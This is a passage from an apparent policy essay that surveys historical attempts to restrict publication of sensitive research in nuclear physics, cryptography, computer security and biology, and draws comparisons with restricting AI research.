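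The appeal court lifted the injunction without deciding the main legal questions: whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they are created, and whether a new combination of public facts can count as a secret. Wellerstein reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of the government's position. MTSU describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and the government withdrew before a higher court could review it.

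In both the Pennsylvania and *Progressive* cases, someone showed the text to officials before publication. The Pennsylvania authors later regretted asking. An author who published without asking might still have faced prosecution, but the government could not have stopped the first copies.

### Working from public sources

The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested the value of nuclear secrecy more directly in the 1960s. In its Nth Country Experiment, it asked a few recent physics PhDs with no access to classified information to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They finished in about two and a half years, and weapons experts reportedly told them that their design would probably have worked.

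The experiment is strong evidence that by the 1960s secrecy could not stop a capable small team from working out a basic design. It is weaker evidence about 1940, because these physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of further publications. They also did not have to produce the uranium or plutonium, and they could describe an experiment and receive a calculated result from the laboratory's specialists, which a real team would have had to obtain for itself.

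Warren had a different answer to claims that outsiders could work out such secrets. He argued that although the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, the answer was not obvious to people with less skill or persistence. Some of those people would be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

### Secrecy, material and industrial plant

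Historians cannot say exactly how many years of delay secrecy caused, because countries that lacked the secret information usually lacked the factories and material too. Secrecy probably had the greatest effect in 1940 and 1941, when a few results could still change a project's path. Weart's list of early discoveries also shows that the bomb had no single "secret". Some steps were public by March 1939, and physicists in several countries reached others independently.

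After 1945, material and industrial plant probably mattered more than knowledge. Most of the roughly $2 billion the United States spent on the wartime project went on producing uranium and plutonium. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, analysts at the RAND Corporation thought Soviet scientists should not have been far behind in knowledge by 1945, although they had worked only on a laboratory scale. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spies had given its scientists secret American information, so the date does not show how long they would have needed without it. Even with that help, they had to build reactors and other plant.

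Many scientists from the bomb project had expected this. According to Wellerstein, they argued that secrecy would only slightly slow another nuclear power and would damage American research. Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist involved in declassification, quotes a committee that doubted hiding scientific information could protect the United States in the long term. These scientists had a professional interest in publishing, but the Soviet test gave their argument some support.

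Warren noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to get. The cost of the necessary industry could explain the small number just as well. Scarce information and high cost also reinforce each other, because a country without details of how to run a plant may pay to build the wrong one.

People sceptical of restrictions on AI research argue that AI lacks this second barrier. A reader of a nuclear paper still needs rare material and specialised factories, while a reader of an AI paper can often test the idea on rented computers. One reply is that training the most capable models takes large numbers of expensive, advanced chips from a few suppliers. That barrier largely disappears once a model's weights are public, but readers of a nuclear document would still have to obtain plutonium.

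## Cryptography and computer security since 1977

Anyone with a computer can turn a published encryption method into a working program without needing a scarce material like plutonium, and copying the program costs almost nothing. Many findings in computer security are just as easy to apply. Both fields are therefore closer to AI research than nuclear physics is, although AI research can require thousands of chips and encrypting a message does not.

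Until the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, faced little competition from academics. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. According to an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, the agency had regarded the technique as classified but accepted that the Stanford researchers had found it without access to secret material.

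### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the institute about a symposium it had planned at Cornell University. He warned that presenting papers on cryptography might expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that he worked for the NSA. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

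According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, the institute went ahead with the session on 10 October, featuring work by Hellman and two of his students. Professors presented some of the students' papers to make sure that their universities would back them legally, but the government took no action.

Later that month, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, one of its computer scientists, had invented. Six months later the patent office ordered him to keep it secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Officials gave him no reason, end date or way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they had hoped to sell.

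Davida protested, his chancellor complained, and newspapers took up the story. Officials lifted his order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. According to Landau's 1988 account, *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, officials explained the Davida order as a "bureaucratic snafu". Both orders ended after public protests, so these cases can't show how long secrecy would have lasted for inventors who complied quietly.

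The NSA also tried to influence research through how it was funded. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds much academic research, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but said it would not accept unexplained objections. Three years later the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who with Adi Shamir had invented RSA, the first widely used public-key system. The NSA suggested that Adleman and Rivest apply to it for funding instead. This would have let the agency review their research for secrecy, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

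The foundation funded both proposals. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to hold it for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for him.

### Voluntary review

Inman wanted an agreement with academics and warned that he might otherwise ask Congress for new powers. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered making authors submit their papers to the agency but rejected the idea. None of its members had obtained a security clearance for the work, and they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

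In 1981 the group proposed an arrangement in which an author could send a manuscript to the NSA when submitting it to a journal. The agency could suggest changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals were free to ignore the result. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and argued that businesses needed strong cryptography to protect themselves from electronic spying.

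The NSA asked for few changes. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982 and Landau counted 35, but both found only two had raised concerns. By 1988 authors had submitted more than 500. The agency no longer gave exact figures, but said it had requested changes in "a small number". At least one researcher withheld work at its request. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 percent of papers, which would mean it had some objection to roughly one in fourteen.

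The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the review had not discouraged academic research in the long term. *Stopping Science*, by Banisar, a critic of the government, is harsher about the wider policy and accuses US agencies of threatening cryptographers and subverting technical standards. The submission figures can't settle this disagreement, because a researcher who expected an objection could choose another topic or send the paper only to a journal. NSA officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach the public before they had finished reading it.

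The scheme also depended on the small size of the field. Wallerstein describes a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had the expertise to judge every paper. A single large AI conference now receives more than 20,000 submissions, and no government agency has comparable expertise in AI.

### An order that came too late and a paper that leaked

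In 1986 three Israeli computer scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, invented a zero-knowledge proof of identity, which lets a smart card prove that it holds a secret number without revealing anything about the number. They applied for a US patent on 9 July and spent the summer giving talks about the work in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at two large conferences in California.

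On 6 January 1987, three days before its deadline, the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The order required the inventors to warn every American who had seen the work and to name every foreigner who had. They had also submitted a paper to a conference in New York, so Shamir wrote to the organisers about destroying the reviewers' copies.

American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA. Officials rescinded the order within two days but did not formally tell Shamir for another month and a half. The official reason was that the inventors were not US citizens. The Army had apparently not known this, or that hundreds of people might already have heard the talks. Shamir believed that the NSA had helped behind the scenes. He presented the paper in New York that May.

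No restriction existed when the inventors gave their talks, so they had not tried to evade one. Their wish for an American patent was the main reason US officials had power over them.

Ralph Merkle, one of the students involved in the 1977 symposium, wrote a paper on fast, cheap software encryption while working for Xerox in California. Xerox gave the paper to the government in 1989 while seeking an export licence for a program. Company executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish it, while the NSA said it had no record of a review. A colleague who had reviewed the draft was concerned that the NSA had restricted its circulation and gave a copy to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant. Gilmore sent it over a computer network to more than 8,000 sites (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*).

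Merkle told the recipients that he disagreed with Gilmore's decision, so the release was a leak rather than displacement. Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox chose not to sue. The NSA's request had worked on Xerox, which wanted an export licence, but the agency had no such leverage over Gilmore, who got the paper through ordinary peer review.

### Secret results that others rediscovered

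Rediscovery has sometimes taken much longer than these quick failures suggest. At GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, James Ellis had the basic idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, and Clifford Cocks devised essentially the RSA system in 1973. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997. Diffie and Hellman at Stanford published the idea about six years after Ellis had it, and the inventors of RSA at MIT published their system less than four years after Cocks had found it.

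Differential cryptanalysis, a method for analysing ciphers, stayed out of the open literature for longer. Engineers at IBM knew of it by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. They strengthened the design against it but, after talking to the NSA, did not explain why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. IBM had simply agreed to keep quiet, and the lag of about sixteen years is one of the longest known for an unclassified commercial project.

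As in nuclear physics, the known cases may not be typical. In the early 1970s there were also very few academic cryptographers who could have made the discoveries. As the field grew, more people looked for new methods, and they had more published work to help them.

### Publishing a program as a book

By the 1990s the main dispute was about software. The US government treated strong encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for almost three years before dropping the case in January 1996.

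The State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included pages of source code, but required a licence for a disk containing the same code. Zimmermann therefore published PGP's source code as a book that people could scan back into a computer. He reasoned that officials would find it politically difficult to ban the export of something available in any library.

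MIT Press published the book in 1995. According to its foreword, exporting it might be illegal because the State Department had not cleared it. International booksellers stocked it anyway. Hortmann (1995), a mathematician in Bremen, Germany, describes reconstructing the program by scanning the pages in a message titled *new source of PGP sourcecode*.

Activists repeated the process with later versions. For one release, they bought twelve volumes with 6,000 pages of code in the United States, took them to Norway and scanned them there. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* quotes the organiser, Ståle Schumacher, as saying that "everything about this is perfectly legal". That version needed many volunteers to proofread the scans, but only two people did the work for the next one, PGP 5.5. They finished so quickly that Camphausen (1998), in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*,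 asked them how they had managed it. By then Zimmermann's company had published tools that made printed code easier to scan, so evading the rule had become easier with practice.

The program's developers used both a different venue and a different jurisdiction. They published the program as a book, which the export rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe turned the book back into a program. The rules made extra work for the volunteers, but everyone could soon download the same program.

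### What the courts decided about source code

Two lawsuits challenged the encryption rules. The rulings were too narrow to prove that the US government can't restrict the publication of code, though people often cite them as proof.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both, but later dropped this requirement for the paper. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

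In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one against the government's licensing rules for encryption code. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear criteria, take as long as they liked and avoid review by a court. It stressed that its decision was narrow and did not hold that all software is protected speech or that the government could never restrict encryption code. In September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so lawyers can't cite it as precedent. The government then relaxed its rules, and the full court never decided the case. In 2003 the district judge dismissed what was left of it after officials gave assurances that Bernstein could continue his research.

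Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. He lost in the district court, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling still stands, though it did not give Junger the right to publish.

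The court added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government may consider this when it regulates. Officials must show that the harm they fear is real and that the restriction would reduce it. The judges did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test, but sent the case back so the lower court could consider the newly relaxed rules. A researcher who wanted to publish dangerous AI code could cite *Junger* to argue that the code is speech, but she might still lose if the government had strong evidence of harm. Evidence that the same code was already available abroad would presumably help her, since a restriction would then do less to prevent the harm.

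### Weak encryption in ordinary products

Critics of the export rules argued that foreigners could easily get strong encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University study, found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 22 percent more than a December 1997 survey had found. Britain made the most, followed by Germany. The foreign products were about as good as American ones on average.

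Only 167 of the 805 products definitely used algorithms that the team classed as strong, and many of the rest still used the ageing DES. The count doesn't measure how many people used each product. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the export rules, helped pay for the study. Even so, a list of 167 strong products is good evidence that a foreign government or company could buy one.

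Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or office software, and the export rules weakened those products for years. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that before late 1996, encryption with keys longer than 40 bits was on the munitions list. American companies often sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, and a trade book from Packt gives Netscape's browser as the most visible example.

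A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a group of ordinary computers could search in the mid-1990s. In 1995 a French researcher recovered one from a Netscape session in eight days using spare machines. American versions usually used 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

Some companies negotiated a compromise. From 1996 the foreign version of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits in a form that only the agency could read. The NSA then had to search for only 40 bits instead of the 64 that protected messages from everyone else.

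In 1992 the NSA defended the export rules in written answers to a journalist, which appear in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy 1992). It said it approved over 90 percent of the licence applications the State Department sent it, and that most countries with an encryption industry had similar controls. The rules probably had more effect than this rate suggests, because companies had little reason to apply for a licence they expected officials to refuse. In a 1996 joint study, the NSA and the Commerce Department acknowledged that the controls may have discouraged American companies from adding better security to general software.

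Foreign competitors took advantage of the weaker encryption in American browsers. According to a government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, the German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption and gained half of the European market for internet banking software in about four years.

The government gave up most of these controls on 14 January 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that industry saw the change as a victory. Programmers could then post open-source encryption code after telling officials where to find it. But in 2015 security researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption made under the old rules, and that attackers could sometimes force a connection to use it.

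The rules therefore failed to keep strong encryption from people who wanted it, but they reduced the security of millions who never thought about it. For an agency that intercepts communications in bulk, this may have been a considerable success, though it is hard to say how large, because many people would have sent their messages unencrypted anyway. The same could happen with AI if a restriction kept a safety or security tool out of commercial products while skilled users obtained it from a foreign website.

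### Four attempts to stop security papers

In computer security, companies have tried to stop publication more often than governments have, usually by arguing that a researcher has stolen a secret or broken a computer-crime law. Four well-known cases ended very differently.

| Case | Already public | What the court did | Delay | Finally removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Michael Lynn, United States, 2005 | Cisco's repair, and the talk itself | Approved a permanent ban that both sides had accepted | None | Pages in the conference book |
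| Boston transit, United States, 2008 | The slides | Banned disclosure for ten days, then refused to extend the ban | Ten days, and the talk was cancelled | Nothing |
| *NXP v. Radboud University*, Netherlands, 2008 | Part of the chip's design | Refused a ban | None | Nothing |
| *Volkswagen v. Garcia*, England, 2013 | Software containing the secret algorithm | Banned publication until trial | Two years | One sentence |

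Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems, had studied Cisco's internet routers and planned to speak about them at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Cisco had already repaired the flaw he used as an example. His employer approved the talk, then agreed with Cisco to cancel it, and workers tore his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned, so his employer could no longer deter him by threatening dismissal, and gave the talk on 27 July 2005. The companies sued the same day, and on 28 July he accepted a permanent injunction against repeating the material. Copies of the slides were soon on several websites, whose owners were not parties to the case.

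Three MIT students planned a talk for August 2008 about weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards. The transit authority sued two days before the talk, and a judge ordered them not to disclose anything that would help people evade the fare system. By then the conference organisers had given attendees a disc with the slides. The authority also released some of the information it was trying to suppress by attaching the students' confidential report to its public court filing. A second judge let the order expire after ten days. He thought the computer-crime law the authority relied on probably did not cover giving a talk. The students said they had always planned to leave out the details someone would need to ride for free.

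The Dutch case concerned the Mifare Classic, a chip used in transport cards and building passes worldwide. In March 2008, researchers at Radboud University told its maker, NXP, about serious weaknesses in the chip, seven months before they planned to publish. German researchers had already described part of its design at a public meeting. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block the paper's publication, but the judge refused, citing freedom of expression. He considered that any harm to NXP would come from selling a flawed chip, not from the publication. The paper appeared that October, as planned.

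Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, who had co-written that paper, faced another lawsuit five years later, after Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham. With a third researcher, they had found weaknesses in a chip that stops thieves from starting a car without its key. They told the chip's maker nine months before a conference in Washington. They had worked out the chip's secret algorithm from a program that anyone had been able to buy online since 2009. Volkswagen argued that the program's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and asked the researchers to publish without it, but they refused.

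The English judge, Colin Birss, accepted that academic freedom was important but gave great weight to the security of millions of cars. He also thought the researchers should have realised the program had a dubious origin. His order of June 2013 kept the paper out of the American conference, and the Dutch authors did not publish it separately. After long negotiations, the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence missing.

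The timing of the orders explains much of the difference. The courts in the Lynn and Boston cases acted after others had copies, while the English court acted before the paper was published. But timing can't explain why NXP lost and Volkswagen won. The Dutch judge gave more weight to the right to publish than the English judge did, and Volkswagen had a better argument that someone had misused a trade secret. A company that can choose where to sue may therefore choose a court more willing to restrict publication, just as an author may choose to publish in a more permissive country.

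The threat of legal action is sometimes enough to stop publication, at least temporarily. In April 2001 Edward Felten of Princeton withdrew a paper on copy protection for music after the recording industry warned him of legal action. He then went to court, and presented the work that August. Researchers without a university's lawyers may drop a paper for good, and few people would hear about it.

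### Coordinated disclosure

Most security researchers now accept a delay in publishing the flaws they find, without a court order. In coordinated disclosure, they report a flaw privately to the software's maker, keep the details secret for a fixed period while the maker repairs it, and then publish. If a flaw affects several companies, an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University may pass on the report and help them agree on a publication date.

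The fixed period before publication came out of a long argument. In the early 1990s the CERT Coordination Center usually kept a flaw quiet until the maker had fixed it, however long that took. Some makers ignored the reports, and frustrated researchers began posting flaws on public mailing lists to force them to act. In 2000 the center limited the wait to 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Since 2021, if the fix arrives in time, the team has usually waited another 30 days after it so that users can install it. If attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets seven days. Google reported in 2020 that makers had fixed about 98 percent of the team's findings within the 90 days.

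Researchers have good reasons to prefer this arrangement to a ban. They know when they can publish, and they keep the credit for the discovery. They also have some power over the maker, because they will publish at the deadline even if the maker has done nothing. Many companies pay for reports and promise not to sue people who follow the rules. Davida, by contrast, received an order with no end date or explanation. China's rules forbid researchers to publish a vulnerability before it is repaired, so they cannot push a slow company to act by threatening to publish.

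The delay exists because users are usually safer if they can install a repair before attackers learn about the flaw. A longer delay is riskier, though, since the rediscovery studies described earlier suggest that other people may find the same flaw in the meantime.

Coordinated disclosure is harder when a repair is slow or involves many companies. In June 2017 Google told processor makers about design flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that affected most modern computers. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, and several other research teams that found them independently agreed to wait. But programmers were preparing repairs in open-source software, where outsiders noticed the unusual changes and began guessing at the reason. The companies had to announce the flaws six days early. The secret still lasted seven months, even though hundreds of people probably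 knew it.

Some products can't be repaired by a software update. The owners of the Mifare cards and the Volkswagen cars needed new hardware, which would have taken years to distribute. If a researcher waits 90 days to publish in such a case, the maker has time to warn its customers, but most of them will still be exposed when the paper appears. Volkswagen went to court even though Garcia and his colleagues had followed the custom by giving nine months' notice.

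## Biology papers that governments or journals tried to hold back

Journal editors and advisory boards have done most of the restricting in biology, usually by asking authors to change or delay their work, and disputes over papers have seldom gone to court. US officials have few other ways to hold back unclassified research. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) explains that Directive 189, the Reagan-era rule described earlier, left them a choice between open publication and classification, with export controls as the only middle course. Classifying results from an open university laboratory is rarely practical after many people have seen them.

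### Two bird-flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014). He submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted a similar one to *Nature*. The US government had funded both teams.

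The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the papers and, in December 2011, unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the articles. It therefore needed the authors and editors to agree. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (2022) describes the request as unprecedented for publicly funded results that their authors had already submitted.

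According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* (2013), the plan would still have given certain authorised researchers the full details. *Science* made its cooperation conditional on this managed access, but nobody set it up. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job.

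In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier also revised their papers to explain more about how the viruses spread. The board met again in March and decided the work was less dangerous than it had first seemed. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's on 2 May.

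Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, whose officials considered sending the revised manuscript to an American journal an export of controlled technology. He first said he would submit it without a licence, but Erasmus applied under protest and received one on 27 April. *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus then went to court to establish that it had never needed the licence. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, holding that the EU's exemption for basic research did not apply, because the team had pursued a practical aim, and that the new results were not yet in the public domain. An appeal court set this judgment aside in July 2015 on the grounds that Erasmus already had its licence and so no longer had a legal interest in a ruling. The case therefore did not settle whether a Dutch biologist needs permission to send such a paper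 to a foreign journal.

The Dutch government could have stopped Fouchier's paper, at least for a time, by refusing the licence, but it had no power over Kawaoka's paper in *Nature*. Readers would still have learned from Kawaoka's paper that a bird-flu virus of this kind could spread between mammals. They would have lacked the details of Fouchier's virus, which differed from Kawaoka's.

In January 2012, while the board deliberated, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on some of their experiments. They later extended it, and ended it in January 2013. By then some countries had met the researchers' conditions for resuming and others had not. The researchers asked colleagues in the United States, and those abroad who relied on American money, to wait until the US government had decided on its rules. The government issued a framework for funding such work in February 2013.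 The moratorium shows that a small field can observe a voluntary pause across borders, though the people who imposed this one also decided when to end it.

The papers appeared about four and six months after the board's first recommendation, with their methods intact. People had no equivalent of a software patch to install in the meantime. The dispute gave governments time to write rules, but it also made the two specialist papers famous. Ehrlich, a retired judge, wrote in the commentary *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

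### Other disputed papers

Biologists have published several other disputed papers after a request to stop or a rejection, and the obstacles differed.

| Work | Obstacle | Where it appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the milk supply, 2005 | US health department asked the journal not to publish | The same journal | About a month |
| New botulinum toxin, 2013 | Authors and editors withheld a genetic sequence | The same journal, without the sequence | About 14 months for the sequence |
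| Editing human embryos, 2015 | Leading journals declined it | A less prominent journal | Under three weeks at the new journal |
| Synthetic horsepox, 2018 | Leading journals declined it | A less selective journal | About 14 months after a talk to health officials |

The 2005 paper presented a mathematical model of an attack on the US milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to print it when the health department asked the journal not to, a request the government could not enforce. The editors postponed the paper, discussed it with officials and then published it in full, arguing that the important information was already public and that the analysis would help people protect the food supply.

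The botulinum case involved much less conflict. In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of the toxin, found in a patient with botulism. No treatment was known to work against it, so they and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish two papers but withhold the genetic sequence until a treatment was available. They shared information with government agencies in the meantime. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration and their colleagues published the bacterium's genome in December 2014, and a paper the following June reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

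Unlike the request over the bird-flu papers, this restriction had a clear purpose and a condition for ending. The researchers who reported the toxin also controlled the bacterium, so another group could not easily rediscover the sequence. But other botulism researchers had trouble checking the claim that the toxin was new, and later work showed that it was largely a hybrid of two known types. Withholding the sequence may have reduced a real danger for a year, or it may have delayed the finding that the toxin was less alarming than it first seemed.

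The other two papers are cases of displacement. Junjiu Huang's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first report of gene editing in human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies. Huang said that *Nature* and *Science* had rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds. *Protein & Cell* received it on 30 March 2015, accepted it two days later and published it on 18 April. Prominent scientists had called for restraint that March, amid rumours of such experiments. The objection to Huang's paper was mainly ethical, so the case is weaker evidence about how editors treat a paper that could help someone build a weapon.

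David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta made horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct, from synthetic DNA. Critics worried that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans described it to a World Health Organization committee in November 2016, and journalists reported it in July 2017. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. An editor at *Science* wrote that it would not add enough new biological knowledge to justify the administrative work of a security review. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's own committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

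That is close to the usual delay for a rejected paper, which is about 18 months according to Ray, Berkwits and Davidoff. The leading journals' refusals therefore seem to have had little more effect than a normal rejection. When the paper appeared, the news that someone had made the virus had already been public for six months, and only the details were new.

Editors and outside reviewers also cleared disputed papers on the 1918 pandemic flu virus and on H7N1, another bird flu, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021). As in nuclear physics, papers that were quietly held back are harder to find, so these cases may make restriction look more hopeless than it is.

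### How many papers journals have flagged

Journal screening records include papers that never became controversial. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American Society for Microbiology began giving extra scrutiny to manuscripts on select agents. Of the 13,929 manuscripts it received between January 2002 and July 2003, it gave 313 the extra screening and referred two, or about one in 7,000 of the total, to its publications board. Some authors had asked to leave out methods for fear of helping terrorists, but the society refused because other scientists could not have repeated the work.

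In February 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science*, *Nature* and the society's journals, said they would modify or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits to society. They seem to have done so very rarely. Nature's journals flagged 28 of about 74,000 biology papers over several years in the mid-2000s and rejected none of them on security grounds. Editors facing such papers have "almost always opted for full publication", according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, often after asking the authors for more detail about safety.

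These low numbers could mean that few biology papers are dangerous or that editors miss many of the dangerous ones. The second possibility is serious because most journals had no written policy. *One Study, Two Paths* cites a survey of 155 journals in which only 7.7 percent, or about 12, had one. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) found little public information about how security reviews worked in practice. A count of the papers a journal flagged is also of limited use without the reasons, since one editor might flag every paper on anthrax and another only a recipe for a weapon.

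Authors can also bypass a journal by posting a preprint. *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017) urged preprint servers to adopt screening and oversight like those of traditional microbiology journals. Even if every server did so, an author could still post the paper on a personal website.

### Stopping the experiments instead

Since the bird-flu dispute, the US government has put most of its effort into deciding which experiments it will fund, because an experiment that is never done produces no paper that could be published elsewhere. The debate centres on "gain-of-function" research, a broad term for work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Officials are mainly concerned about experiments that could make a germ more harmful or easier to spread.

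In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Agencies could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause first affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later allowed ten to continue. The NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals. In 2019 journalists reported that the department had approved new bird-flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

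The pause did not stop anyone from publishing existing results, and it did not apply to laboratories with other funding. Epstein notes that the policies that replaced it, up to one issued in 2024, also covered only government-funded research. Extending them to private work would require new regulations under existing law or an act of Congress.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also suspended federally funded experiments that it defined as dangerous.

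The order is unusually strict about work abroad. Agencies must stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organizations in "countries of concern" such as China, and in any country whose oversight falls short of American standards. They must also stop funding other biological research there if it could threaten public health or security. Every recipient of a federal life-science grant must certify that it does not run, take part in or fund dangerous research abroad that breaks the order's rules. An institution that violates the order can lose its current funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years.

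The certification closes one route around a funding ban. Without it, an American university could keep its federal grants while using private money to do the prohibited experiments at a foreign laboratory. Under the order, a university that did this would risk all its federal life-science funding, but a foreign institute that takes no American money has no such funding to lose.

The deadlines passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The White House approved one on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, to replace the 2024 policy. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment whose results could seriously harm society, including work that makes a germ more transmissible or recreates an extinct one. A new independent body must review borderline proposals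 before an agency can fund them.

The ban is therefore official policy, but agencies needed more time to set up the review system. The policy gave them 90 days, until mid-October 2026, to create the review body. It gives two different deadlines for their detailed guidance, 120 days and 180 days, which would mean mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In the meantime, projects that NIH had flagged under the 2025 order stayed paused, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis.

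Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy anywhere from too loosely to too strictly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Researchers who can't predict how strictly officials will apply it may avoid even permitted work.

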